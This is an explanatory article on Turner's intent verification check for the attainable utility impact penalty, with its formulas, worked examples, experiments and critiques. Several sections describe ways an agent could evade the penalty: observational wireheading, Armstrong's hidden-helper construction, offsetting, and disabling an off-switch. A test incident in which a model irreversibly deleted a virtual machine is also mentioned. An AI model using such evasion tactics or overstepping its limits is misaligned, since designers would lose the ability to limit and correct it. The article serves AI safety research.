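# Intent verification: checking that an AI's actions serve its goal and do not merely evade an impact penalty

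## Impact penalties and why an agent would game them

Intent verification is a proposed safety check on the actions of an artificial agent, a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal set by its designers. It works alongside an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score according to how much an action changes things compared with doing nothing. The penalty should keep an agent with a badly chosen goal from doing much damage, but a capable agent might find plans that keep the measured penalty low while the real effect stays large. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed intent verification in 2018 to rule out such plans. It rejects any action that does not make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would.

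### Why designers want an agent that changes little

Suppose a robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to argue that an agent whose goal concerns one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption there for even a tiny advantage in its task.

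The problem grows with the agent's power. A weak system told to filter spam will sort messages. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a very powerful one could also satisfy the goal by shutting down the internet, and could rid a patient of cancer by killing her.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this worry. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, the robot's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an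 attribute its goal does include, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total value of 20, and none can fall below 0. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally, ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two. Its own measure rises from 10 to about 14.1, but the total value falls from 20 to about 14.1.

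Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large, and offered their results as theoretical support for impact avoidance. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth shows that this guarantee holds only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, which is not always the case. In his two-attribute example, a world with 2 units each of happiness and beauty improves from a total of 4 to about 4.25 when an optimizer pursues happiness alone. A world that starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to the same 4.25. Whether an incomplete goal does harm therefore depends on how much there was to lose. This fits a remark by Amodei and colleagues that side effects should be negative on average because the existing state of the world may already reflect human preferences.

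Real agents can cause side effects by mistake as well as by pursuing a goal too hard. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test environment in which language models operate business software, OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine while working on a task in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A working impact penalty ought to discourage both kinds of side effect.

The attraction of a penalty is that designers would not have to say which changes are bad. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines an agent with orders to paint all cars pink. Designers would like it to paint the cars and leave as small a footprint as possible otherwise, and in particular not to use self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car. "Have few side effects" may be a much simpler idea to specify than a complete list of bad effects. Armstrong and Levinstein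 wrote the general form as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact counts. They wanted $u$ to have an upper limit and $R$ to have none, so that no gain in the goal could pay for an enormous impact.

We still have to choose what $R$ measures. If it counted the particles an action affects, all actions would look equally drastic, because even a sneeze exerts a slight gravitational pull on atoms in distant galaxies.

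### Attainable utility and the 2018 penalty

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Turning the planet into paperclips would make many other projects less feasible, while making one paperclip would leave nearly all of them as feasible as before. He named the resulting method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

At each discrete step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. Its history, $h$, is the record of all actions and observations so far. The null action, $\varnothing$, is to do nothing. A plan is a sequence of actions. A utility function gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and the main goal, $u_A$, is the utility function the agent is told to pursue. The agent plans within an epoch, a fixed period over which penalties accumulate. Turner's example is 100 years, chosen to be far longer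 than designers would want the agent's plans to run.

The attainable utility of a goal is how well an agent could achieve that goal from now on if it pursued it optimally. Turner compares the difference between utility and attainable utility to the difference between the dollars a person has and the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally. For a utility function $u$, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

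$$Q_u(ha)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\bigl[u(x)\mid ha,\pi\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that picks each later action based on what the agent has observed by then, and $x$ is the part of the history that starts with $a$ and runs for $m$ further steps. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over what the agent might observe, using the probabilities in its own model of the world, and the "max" selects the best policy for $u$. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so its attainable utility is 0 for every goal.

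The penalty asks how far an action moves these values. For an action $a$ within a plan,

$$\text{Penalty}(a)=\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}w_u\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb E\,Q_u(h^{a})-\mathbb E\,Q_u(h^{\varnothing})\Bigr|,\qquad w_u=2^{-\ell(u)}.$$

In the history $h^{a}$ the agent takes the action and then does nothing until the plan would have ended. In $h^{\varnothing}$ it does nothing throughout. The set $\mathcal U$ contains the auxiliary goals, whose attainable utility the penalty tracks. In the idealized version it contains every utility function a computer could calculate. The weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$ shrinks as the description of a goal gets longer, so simple goals count most. No real system could handle such a set, so a practical one would use a short list. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested a later version of the penalty in small grid worlds and found that as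 few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals sufficed.

The two histories in the formula differ by a single action. If the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, the agent calculates the penalty for the walk by comparing opening the door and then doing nothing with opening the door, walking across and then doing nothing. In both cases, it calculates the attainable utilities at the point when the plan would have ended. This long-term penalty misses changes that fade before then, such as a temporary boost to the agent's own abilities, so Turner added an immediate penalty, which uses the attainable utilities straight after the action. The larger of the two penalties applies.

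Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable agent could be more useful. If an agent expected its operators to shut it down and could hide from them, hiding would increase its ability to reach almost any goal. As Turner and colleagues explain, a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

Turner also proved that an action cannot change the attainable utility of the main goal without changing that of at least one other goal. An agent with all computable goals in its auxiliary set therefore cannot advance its own goal without some penalty. However, the theorem sets no minimum penalty, and Turner acknowledged that it does not show that every impactful action gets a meaningful one.

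A raw penalty of, say, 0.003 means little until there is something to compare it with. Turner's yardstick is the impact unit, the penalty of a small reference action such as signalling a device to make one paperclip. The agent recalculates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value it has ever found. The designers then choose a budget $N$, the number of such units they will tolerate. With $I$ standing for the impact unit, the agent scores a plan made up of the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ by

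$$\text{Score}=u_A-\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_1)+\cdots+\text{Penalty}(a_n)}{N\,I}.$$

The main goal contributes at most 1 to an action's score, and doing nothing never scores below 0, so an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1 always scores lower than doing nothing. Turner therefore assigns a fixed penalty of 1.01 to any action he wants to forbid outright. If the impact unit is zero, for example, every action except $\varnothing$ receives this penalty, and the agent does nothing.

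As written, the score covers only future steps, so an agent could use up its budget and then plan again with a full one. Turner's final correction is to have the agent subtract the penalties it has already incurred during the epoch from the score of any plan that involves acting. At each step, the agent finds the best plan for the rest of the epoch and takes the first action in it.

### The paint bucket

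In Turner's smallest example, an agent stands in a corner of a grid, with a bucket of paint to its right and a closet with a one-way door below it. The agent can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the neighbouring square, or enter the closet, which it can't leave. Its main goal is for the square to be painted. The four auxiliary goals, each with a weight of 1/4, are that the square is painted, that it is unpainted, that the agent is in the closet, and that the agent is outside it. The budget $N$ is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5.

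If the agent does nothing, all four goals remain fully attainable. The table shows what is still attainable after each action, and the score that results.

| Action | Painted | Unpainted | In closet | Outside | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Main goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter closet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

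Painting rules out one goal, an unpainted square. Entering the closet rules out two, because the agent can then neither leave nor reach the paint. Entering also does nothing for the main goal. So the agent paints the square and then does nothing. The result also depends on the scale. With an impact unit of 0.2, painting would score 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the agent would not paint.

### Lowering the number instead of the impact

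The agent in this example scores 1/2 out of a possible 1. It has already fully achieved its main goal, so the missing 1/2 is all due to the penalty. Any trick that removed the penalty would be worth as much to the agent as half of its main goal.

Subtracting a penalty from the goal score gives the agent a second objective, keeping the penalty small. Between two plans that serve the main goal equally well, the agent picks the one with the lower penalty. Suppose it can take a preparatory action that adds $c$ to the scaled penalty but reduces later penalties by $r$. Its score changes by $r-c$, so the agent benefits whenever $r$ is greater than $c$, even if the action contributes nothing to the main goal. The benefit is the same whether the action reduces the agent's real impact or only the measurement of it.

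If the agent could raise the impact unit from 0.5 to 1, perhaps by making the paperclip device more wasteful, painting would score 3/4 instead of 1/2 even with the same amount of paint on the floor. Turner anticipated this and applied the 1.01 penalty to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. His formula also makes every penalty a sum of absolute values, which cannot be negative, so no later action, including cleaning up, can reduce the total the agent has already accumulated.

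Other impact measures have similar problems. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for the influence it could have over its surroundings, but noted that the agent might then destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Arbital describes an agent that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant by other means. Both are thought experiments that assume the agent searches through plans for the highest score. Under that assumption, a more intelligent agent makes the problem worse because it can search more plans, so a penalty could pass every test on a weak agent and still fail with a stronger one.

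Turner's measure can assign a small penalty to an action that matters a great deal to people. People care about their own ability to achieve their goals, but the penalty uses the agent's ability as a convenient proxy, and the agent calculates it from its own predicted observations over a limited period.

*Safe impact measure* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2015) set the standard for such measures. An impact measure for an advanced agent must capture "so much variance that there is no clever strategy" for evading it, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. Yudkowsky proposed an extreme trial, the Omni Test, in which even an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe should find no way to have a large influence that the measure rates as small. Turner opened his own post with Yudkowsky's demand and argued that AUP passes the test, because an all-powerful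 agent can reverse anything, so its impact unit is zero and it does nothing. He called this result trivial and unrepresentative of how the agent would generally behave, and he did not claim that AUP was ready for a highly capable system.

Turner had reason for caution, since people had already pointed out four tactics for gaming the penalty: building a device that feeds the agent observations under which its attainable utilities appear unchanged, offsetting in advance, delaying an effect until after the epoch, and muting or avoiding people's reactions to the agent's plans. He thought there were probably more. He looked for a feature the tactics shared instead of patching them one at a time, and found that each seems to need at least one action that does not help the main goal.

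## How intent verification works

The four known tactics for gaming the penalty are very different. One is to build a device that feeds the agent false observations, and another is to delay an effect until after the epoch. But an agent with no penalty to reduce would usually have no reason to use any of them, and Turner based his check on this fact.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner reasoned that an agent working towards a goal should take only actions that it predicts will make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would, since otherwise it could do nothing. If a plan serves only the main goal, every action in it should contribute to that goal, however finely we divide the plan. An action that only lowers the penalty does not contribute. Turner suspected that this difference was the simple boundary between ordinary plans and undesirable offsetting in advance.

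### The step test

The check needs a number for how attainable the main goal is after a given action. The penalty already uses such numbers, but it looks at a fixed number of steps starting from the action. Intent verification uses a variant that ends with the epoch:

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(ha)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\bigl[u_A(h_{1:T})\mid ha,\pi\bigr].$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the current epoch, and $h_{1:T}$ is the whole history from the agent's first step to that point. $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ is the value of $u_A$ that the agent expects at the end of the epoch if it takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy for the main goal. Because the whole history counts, this value includes paperclips that the agent has already made. It excludes the auxiliary goals and anything that would happen after the epoch.

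An action passes the step test if

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(ha)>Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h\varnothing).$$

The inequality is strict, so an action fails if it leaves the main goal exactly as attainable as doing nothing would. A failed action receives the penalty of 1.01 that Turner uses for any forbidden action. The null action is exempt, so the agent always has at least one permitted option.

### Why a charge of 1.01 is enough

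Take any plan that contains a failed action. Its score is the main goal's value minus all the scaled penalties. The main goal is worth at most 1, the failed action costs 1.01, and no other penalty can be negative. Therefore

$$\text{Score}\le 1-1.01=-0.01.$$

Doing nothing for the rest of the epoch scores at least 0, so it always beats the plan with the failed action. A penalty of exactly 1 would not be enough, because a plan that achieved the goal perfectly and had no other penalties would tie with inaction at 0.

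The argument also covers plans that depend on what the agent observes. Suppose the agent would take the failed action only after some unlikely observation. In that branch of the plan, we can replace the failed action and everything after it with inaction. This loses at most 1 on the main goal and avoids at least 1.01 in penalties. The penalties for earlier actions stay the same, because the agent calculates each one assuming it does nothing afterwards. So the best plan has no failed action in any branch.

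This proof shows that the agent will obey the check if it actually maximizes the score and its goal has an upper limit of 1. The proof doesn't cover whether the check picks out the right actions.

### Five steps of making paperclips

In a hypothetical example that does not come from Turner, an agent has five steps left in its epoch. It can make one paperclip per step, and each adds 0.2 to its main goal. It could also spend a step installing a device that lowers its measured penalty but does not help make paperclips.

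| Action in the first step | Most paperclips possible by the end | $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ | Step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a paperclip | 5 | 1.0 | Passes |
| Do nothing | 4 | 0.8 | Exempt |
| Install the device | 4 | 0.8 | Fails |

Installing the device uses up a step, just as idling does, and for the main goal the two are equally good.

Suppose the designers allow a budget of 10 impact units and each paperclip uses one, for a scaled penalty of 0.1. Installing the device also carries a penalty of 0.1, but the device removes all later penalties. Making five paperclips without the device scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Installing the device and then making four scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so an agent with only the impact penalty installs it. The step test raises the installation penalty from 0.1 to 1.01, which lowers that plan's score to −0.21, so the agent makes five paperclips without the device.

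An action can pass the step test even if it produces nothing by itself. Suppose the paperclip machine is off and needs one step to start. Switching it on now would leave time for four paperclips, while waiting a step would leave time for only three, so switching it on would pass by 0.8 to 0.6. The test therefore allows preparation, as long as it is for the main goal.

### A future without the penalty

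The policy inside $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ maximizes $u_A$ alone. When the agent tests an action, it assumes that from the next step onwards it will pursue its main goal with no impact penalty. The check depends on this assumption, even though the agent will not actually behave this way.

If we used the penalized score instead, the best achievable score in the paperclip example would be 0.7 after installing the device and 0.6 after making a paperclip. After doing nothing it would be 0.5, since the agent could still install the device one step later. The device would therefore pass by a wider margin than the paperclip. The device is useful only for lowering a penalty, so it has no value once we imagine a future in which the agent has no penalty.

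Turner relied on the same property when he discussed self-improvement. He expected the impact penalty to discourage general improvements to an agent's abilities, because they would change the attainable utility of many goals. A more exotic improvement that worked only while the agent was maximizing its penalized score could escape the penalty. But he thought that it would fail intent verification, because it would be no use to an agent that pursued $u_A$ alone.

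This assumption can make the step test reject ordinary, useful work. A powerful agent without a penalty might do something drastic, such as taking control of the world's steel supply, and making one paperclip today could add nothing to what it would achieve that way.

It also means that the check does not limit impact. In one of Turner's examples, an agent is in the leftmost of three squares and its goal is to reach the rightmost one. Suppose it is 95% sure that a human is about to switch it off, and it can disable the off-switch. Disabling the switch raises the attainable utility of the main goal from about 0.05 to 1, so the action easily passes the step test, and the impact penalty has to stop it. If the agent has three equally weighted auxiliary goals, one for being in each square, disabling the switch changes the attainable utility of each by 0.95. With an impact unit of 0.5 and a budget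 of 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which is more than the agent could gain from any goal.

Intent verification supplements the impact penalty but could not replace it, because an agent that gains power to serve its main goal would pass the check.

### What "intent" means here

In intent verification, the agent compares two predictions from its own model of the world. Despite the name, the check does not examine the agent's motives, so two agents with the same model, goal and history would get the same verdict on an action even if they had arrived at it by different reasoning.

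The check is therefore only as accurate as the agent's model. The agent will approve the device if it wrongly predicts that the device will speed up its paperclip machine, and it will reject a useful tool if it fails to predict that the tool will help.

Small estimation errors can also let useless actions pass, because Turner's step test sets no minimum improvement. An action passes if it helps at all, even if most of its advantage comes from lowering the penalty. A practical system would have to estimate $Q^{\text{epoch}}$, and its estimates would be slightly off. Suppose an action and inaction both have a true value of 0.8, and the errors in the two estimates are independent and equally likely to go either way. The useless action will then score higher than inaction about half the time. Designers could require a minimum improvement, say 0.01, but that would also block useful actions that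 contribute less.

### Granularity and the greedy version

The step test works best when each action is small. If the agent in the five-step example could choose two steps of behaviour at a time, it could choose "make a paperclip and install the device" as a single action. This would leave three steps for making paperclips, giving four paperclips in total and a value of 0.8. Doing nothing for two steps would give a value of 0.6. The combined action therefore passes, although installing the device would have failed as a separate action.

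Turner recognized the problem. His example of a coarse action was "go to the store and buy food", which could contain almost anything along the way. For such cases he suggested allowing only the null action and the action that is best for the main goal:

$$\text{Allowed}=\{\varnothing\}\cup\Bigl\{a:\;Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(ha)=\max_{b}\,Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(hb)\Bigr\}.$$

In the two-step example, the best action is to make two paperclips, which keeps the value at 1.0. The combined action reaches only 0.8, so the greedy version rejects it. Turner described this approach as "riding the optimal plan until it becomes too impactful". The agent follows the same plan as an ordinary maximizer of $u_A$, and the impact penalty determines only when it must stop.

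This leaves the agent very little choice. If the best first move for the main goal is to seize resources on a large scale, the agent may either do that or do nothing, and the penalty rules out the first option. The agent can no longer follow a modest plan that would have made a few paperclips safely. Perhaps for this reason, Turner mentioned that one might also allow actions that are nearly the best, but he did not say how near. In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 would still exclude the combined action, while a tolerance of 0.2 would allow it.

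The greedy version can allow actions that the step test rejects, because the two treat ties differently. If the agent has a sixth step but only five paperclips still count, it has a step to spare, so making a paperclip, doing nothing and installing the device all have a value of 1.0. The step test rejects both the paperclip and the device, because neither is strictly better than doing nothing. The greedy version allows both, because both are tied for best. Whether the agent installs the device then depends on the penalty, which the device is designed to lower. A usable greedy version would need a rule for ties, and Turner did not give one.

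Dividing behaviour into very small actions avoids the bundling problem but can raise the total penalty. Suppose an activity first raises the attainable utility of some goal from 0.5 to 0.7 and then brings it back to 0.5. The total change is 0 if the activity counts as one action, but 0.4 if it counts as two, because each action changes the utility by 0.2. Turner showed that, in general, a finer division never reduces the total long-term penalty. The impact unit is still the penalty of a single reference action, so the scaled total cannot fall either. Designers who split actions finely for the step test may therefore need a larger budget for the same work.

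### What Turner claimed and what he left open

Turner's proof that cleaning up cannot lower the accumulated penalty covers only offsetting after the fact. He had no proof for offsetting in advance, and wrote only that intent verification "appears to cut off" the incentive for it. He still ticked "No Offsetting" in his list of properties an impact measure should have, explaining that a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true".

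He relied on the check elsewhere in the list too. He used it in arguing that the agent would have no reason to restrain other people to keep its penalty low, and that the measure was robust. He called it the most likely path to a formal argument that AUP avoids the usual failures of impact measures. He also said he had left another idea out of the post because intent verification seemed to make it unnecessary. But he only "speculated" that the check would eliminate strange behaviour, and thought it "quite likely" that something like the greedy version would do so completely.

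Turner had two weaker safeguards to fall back on. The first is that an elaborate trick takes resources to carry out. The second, which he called approval incentives, requires the operators to commit to switching the agent off when they see bad behaviour. Any action that changes the chance of a shutdown then also changes the agent's attainable utilities, which increases its penalty. He did not think either was a decisive argument.

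He conceded that even the step test might be too strict, but said that this was "preferable to being too lax". That preference is sensible for a safety check, but strictness alone doesn't make a check worth having, since a rule that blocked every action would stop an agent from doing any work.

He left open whether the step test is sufficient or whether designers need to tie the agent more closely to what an ordinary maximizer of $u_A$ would do. He also asked whether some bad behaviour could serve both the penalized score and the original goal without being caught by either the penalty or intent verification. Intent verification flags actions that an ordinary maximizer would not take, so it gives no protection against harm that an ordinary maximizer would also cause. If the penalty for that harm is small, nothing else in the design prevents it.

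A third question was whether the penalty should be the same however one divides behaviour into actions. Some people had suggested to Turner that it should. He found this intuitive but was unsure whether it was necessary once intent verification was in place.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Turner's 2018 post reports experiments in seven small grid worlds, where he compared AUP agents with an agent that simply maximized reward. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a block irretrievably into a corner. In others, it had to avoid running over a dog or disabling its own off-switch. He took the results as support for the basic premises of the penalty, but relayed the objection that such tests were like demonstrating an ideal reasoner's intelligence by having it play tic-tac-toe. He reported no experiments with intent verification, which he proposed later in the post.

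One of the worlds did test for offsetting. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and could then put the vase back to restore the original course of events. Turner's formula already rules out this kind of offsetting after the fact, even without the check.

In December 2018, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* announced a paper with a "simplified formalization" of AUP and new experiments. It listed among the results some support for setting the impact budget by starting low and raising it gradually. The paper itself, *Conservative Agency*, contains no intent verification, either in its definitions or in its tests. Turner and colleagues defined the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

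$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda P}{S},$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $P$ is the penalty for the action and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The scale $S$ is usually the total attainable utility of the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. The epoch and the charge of 1.01 are gone. Adding the check to this version would take some work, because rewards here have no general upper limit and accumulate over time. A charge of 1.01 might not outweigh them, so designers would need a larger charge or would have to remove failed actions from the agent's options altogether.

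The experiments compared seven agents in five grid worlds: the full AUP agent, four variants of it, a standard learning agent and an agent that used relative reachability, an earlier measure that penalizes making states harder to reach. Only the full AUP agent achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. The agents could move in four directions or do nothing, and the worlds contained crates, vases and a pacing human, among other things. The agents could not build a device to evade their own penalty, so their good behaviour is not evidence about the tactics that intent verification is meant to stop.

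One failure bears on the check indirectly. In the world called Correction, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, and the designers want it to leave the switch alone. A variant that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues explain this with an auxiliary goal of staying switched on. With the paper's default discounting of future rewards, that goal has a value of 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step, because the best policy for staying on would disable the switch at the next opportunity. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with shutting down would have made it 250. The full AUP agent avoided the mistake by simulating several steps of inaction.

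The step test makes the same kind of one-step comparison. It likewise assumes that after one step of inaction the agent will do whatever is best for the goal in question. This is why one spare step was enough to erase the difference between working and waiting in the paperclip example.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the simplified penalty by replacing attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting $\lambda$ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting $\lambda$ changes the penalty's weight, while intent verification would be a separate test of whether each action helps the main goal.

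## A device that hides gained power from the penalty

The first tactic on Turner's list is observational wireheading. Wireheading usually means that an agent takes control of the signal that measures its performance instead of performing well. Here the agent takes control of its own observations so that the impact penalty registers no change. Turner credited the idea to Daniel Demski, who suggested it when Turner visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley in the summer of 2018.

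The tactic works because the penalty measures ability through what the agent would observe. Suppose an agent's main goal is to make paperclips, and one of its auxiliary goals is to keep a green lamp in view of its camera. It can currently keep the lamp in view at most 60% of the time, so the attainable utility of the lamp goal is 0.6. If the agent took over a factory full of robots, it could raise this to 0.9, and the penalty would count the difference of 0.3. But the agent could also put a device between the camera and itself that hides the lamp just often enough to keep the attainable utility at 0.6. The penalty would then count no change for the lamp goal, while the factory made as many paperclips as it could.

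Other auxiliary goals would need other adjustments, so the device has to detect which goal the agent is pursuing. It can do this because the agent calculates the attainable utility of the lamp goal by imagining that it pursues that goal from now on. In that imagined future, the device detects that the agent is looking for lamps and makes the adjustment for that goal.

Such a device would be hard to get right. Attainable utility is what the best possible policy would achieve, so if the device showed more lamps to an agent that seemed to want something else, a lamp-seeking agent would imitate such an agent and score above 0.6. A more reliable device would respond to every sequence of actions with the same observations the agent would have received without it, so it would not need to detect the goal.

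### Armstrong's construction

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on low impact with Levinstein, described a plan of this kind in September 2018. His agent has at least three options on its first turn. It can take the null action, $\varnothing$; a dummy action, $a_{\text{null}}$, which has a different name but also does nothing; or $a_{\text{sub}}$, which creates a powerful helper. After the first turn, taking $a_{\text{sub}}$ does nothing.

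The helper makes sure that the agent's later observations are exactly as likely as they would have been after inaction:

$$P(o\mid a_{\text{sub}},h')=P(o\mid a_{\text{null}},h')=P(o\mid\varnothing,h').$$

Here $o$ is the next observation, and $h'$ is everything the agent has done and observed since the first action. The equation holds for every $h'$, so the agent cannot reveal the helper by behaving differently. Apart from this task, the helper maximizes the main goal without any penalty.

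Armstrong argued that the penalty for creating this helper is about the same as the penalty for the dummy action. Some utility functions ignore the agent's first action and depend only on later actions and observations. The helper leaves the possible later actions and observations unchanged, so the attainable utility for these functions is the same after all three actions, and they add nothing to the penalty.

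The remaining utility functions do depend on the first action. Armstrong paired each with a mirror image in which $a_{\text{sub}}$ and $a_{\text{null}}$ swap roles. The table gives a hypothetical example based on the lamp.

| Utility function | After $\varnothing$ | After $a_{\text{sub}}$ | After $a_{\text{null}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp in view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lamp in view, plus 0.2 if the first action was $a_{\text{sub}}$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
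| Lamp in view, plus 0.2 if the first action was $a_{\text{null}}$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If each function has a weight of 1/3, both actions have a penalty of about 0.07. The second function adds exactly as much to the helper's penalty as the third adds to the dummy action's.

To show this for all utility functions, let $\sigma$ be the operation that swaps $a_{\text{sub}}$ and $a_{\text{null}}$ wherever either is the first action in a history. The mirror image of $u$ is the function $\sigma(u)$ that gives each history the value $u$ gives to the swapped history. Since the two actions lead to the same observations with the same probabilities,

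$$Q_{\sigma(u)}(a_{\text{null}})=Q_u(a_{\text{sub}})\quad\text{and}\quad Q_{\sigma(u)}(\varnothing)=Q_u(\varnothing).$$

The change measured by $u$ for the helper thus equals the change measured by $\sigma(u)$ for the dummy action. Turner's idealized penalty includes both members of each pair and gives them similar weights, because their descriptions should be about equally long. The total penalties for the helper and the dummy action are therefore about the same.

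The penalties could differ by some constant factor, because a mirror image may have a slightly longer description and each extra bit halves its weight. But that factor depends on how one writes down the two actions and does not grow with the helper's effect on the world.

Turner had expected every action other than $\varnothing$ to carry some penalty just for being different. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he suggested that this would affect all actions equally and that the impact unit would account for it. If he was right, the agent incurs about the same penalty for creating the helper as for pressing a button that isn't connected to anything. It can then do nothing for the rest of the epoch, without further penalty, while the helper works.

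### Goals about observations and goals about the world

Armstrong admitted to "a slight cheat" in this argument. He had said that the helper maximizes $u_A$, but Turner defined utility functions over the agent's actions and observations, and the helper does not change the observations. If the main goal counts only the paperclips that the agent sees, the agent would have no reason to create a helper that makes a billion paperclips out of sight.

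Armstrong's answer was to define the main goal as the agent's best guess at the number of paperclips in the world. This is still a function of the history, because the agent bases its guess on its record of actions and observations. That record includes creating a helper, so the agent would conclude that there are very many paperclips, even though it never sees them, and the value of its main goal would rise.

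The auxiliary set also contains this function, and the penalty measures a large change for it. But the set contains the mirror image too, which estimates many paperclips after the dummy action and few after the helper. The mirror image is wrong as an estimate of paperclips, but as a formula over actions and observations it is about as simple as the original, so the penalty gives the two similar weights. Armstrong traced the problem to the fact that the swap preserves the length of a description but not its connection to the world.

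He also gave an example of the opposite error, in which the penalty is too large. An action switches on a scrambler that changes which action reaches the outside world, following a fixed rule that the agent knows. To press the left button, the agent issues whichever command the scrambler will turn into "left". Nothing outside has changed, but the penalty may be huge, because it is calculated as if the agent issued only the null command from then on, and the scrambler would turn those commands into arbitrary actions. Turner replied that the scrambler really does interfere with the agent's ability to do nothing, and that a scrambler that swapped only the other actions would have a penalty near zero. Armstrong accepted that this case was probably harmless, except perhaps if someone blackmailed the agent by threatening to switch the scrambler on.

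The helper is the more serious case, and Armstrong thought it had an obvious fix. Designers could replace the set of all utility functions with functions that measure large effects on the world. However, this would make Turner's penalty nearly the same as one of Armstrong's earlier proposals.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein called that proposal "twenty billion questions". The designers choose a very large and varied collection of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is switched on, and how likely it would have been otherwise. The penalty is the largest difference:

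$$R=\max_{w}\,\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\bigr|.$$

$X$ means the AI is switched on, $\neg X$ means it is not, and $V_w$ is the list of values in a possible world $w$. If one combination of values has a probability of 30% without the AI and 31% with it, and no other combination's probability changes by more, the penalty is 0.01.

Nobody has to measure the variables, and their definitions can be crude. The stock exchange figure could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of them. The designers have to leave out anything too closely tied to the AI. For example, its electricity consumption would always differ between the two cases, while the whole county's might not noticeably change.

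This penalty should apply to Armstrong's helper. A helper that turned the world's steel into paperclips would affect stock prices and electricity use, whatever the agent's camera showed. The agent knows it created the helper, so it would predict those changes.

The formula can also miss large changes because it takes only the largest difference in probability. With billions of variables, every combination is very unlikely. Suppose there are a million equally likely combinations without the AI and a million entirely different ones with it. The largest difference is then only one in a million, even though the AI has completely changed which futures are possible. Adding up the differences instead would solve this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for other versions of the measure.

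A second weakness is that the agent estimates the penalty with its own model of the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) states the necessary assumption that the agent will not tamper with its model to cheat itself. Armstrong and Levinstein had raised a similar concern, that if the designers identify the AI's probability estimates as, in effect, the output of a particular box, the AI could physically modify the box. The chosen variables therefore defeat a device that alters the agent's observations, but not one that alters its beliefs.

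The repair would also conflict with what Turner wanted from his measure. He wrote in his post that impact "isn't about a list of variables", and he counted it as a success that his measure required no knowledge of human values. Naiff and Goel argue that any useful list does require such knowledge. They describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the orbits of the planets shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Victoria Krakovna, who developed the relative reachability measure with colleagues, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both independent of human values and useful.

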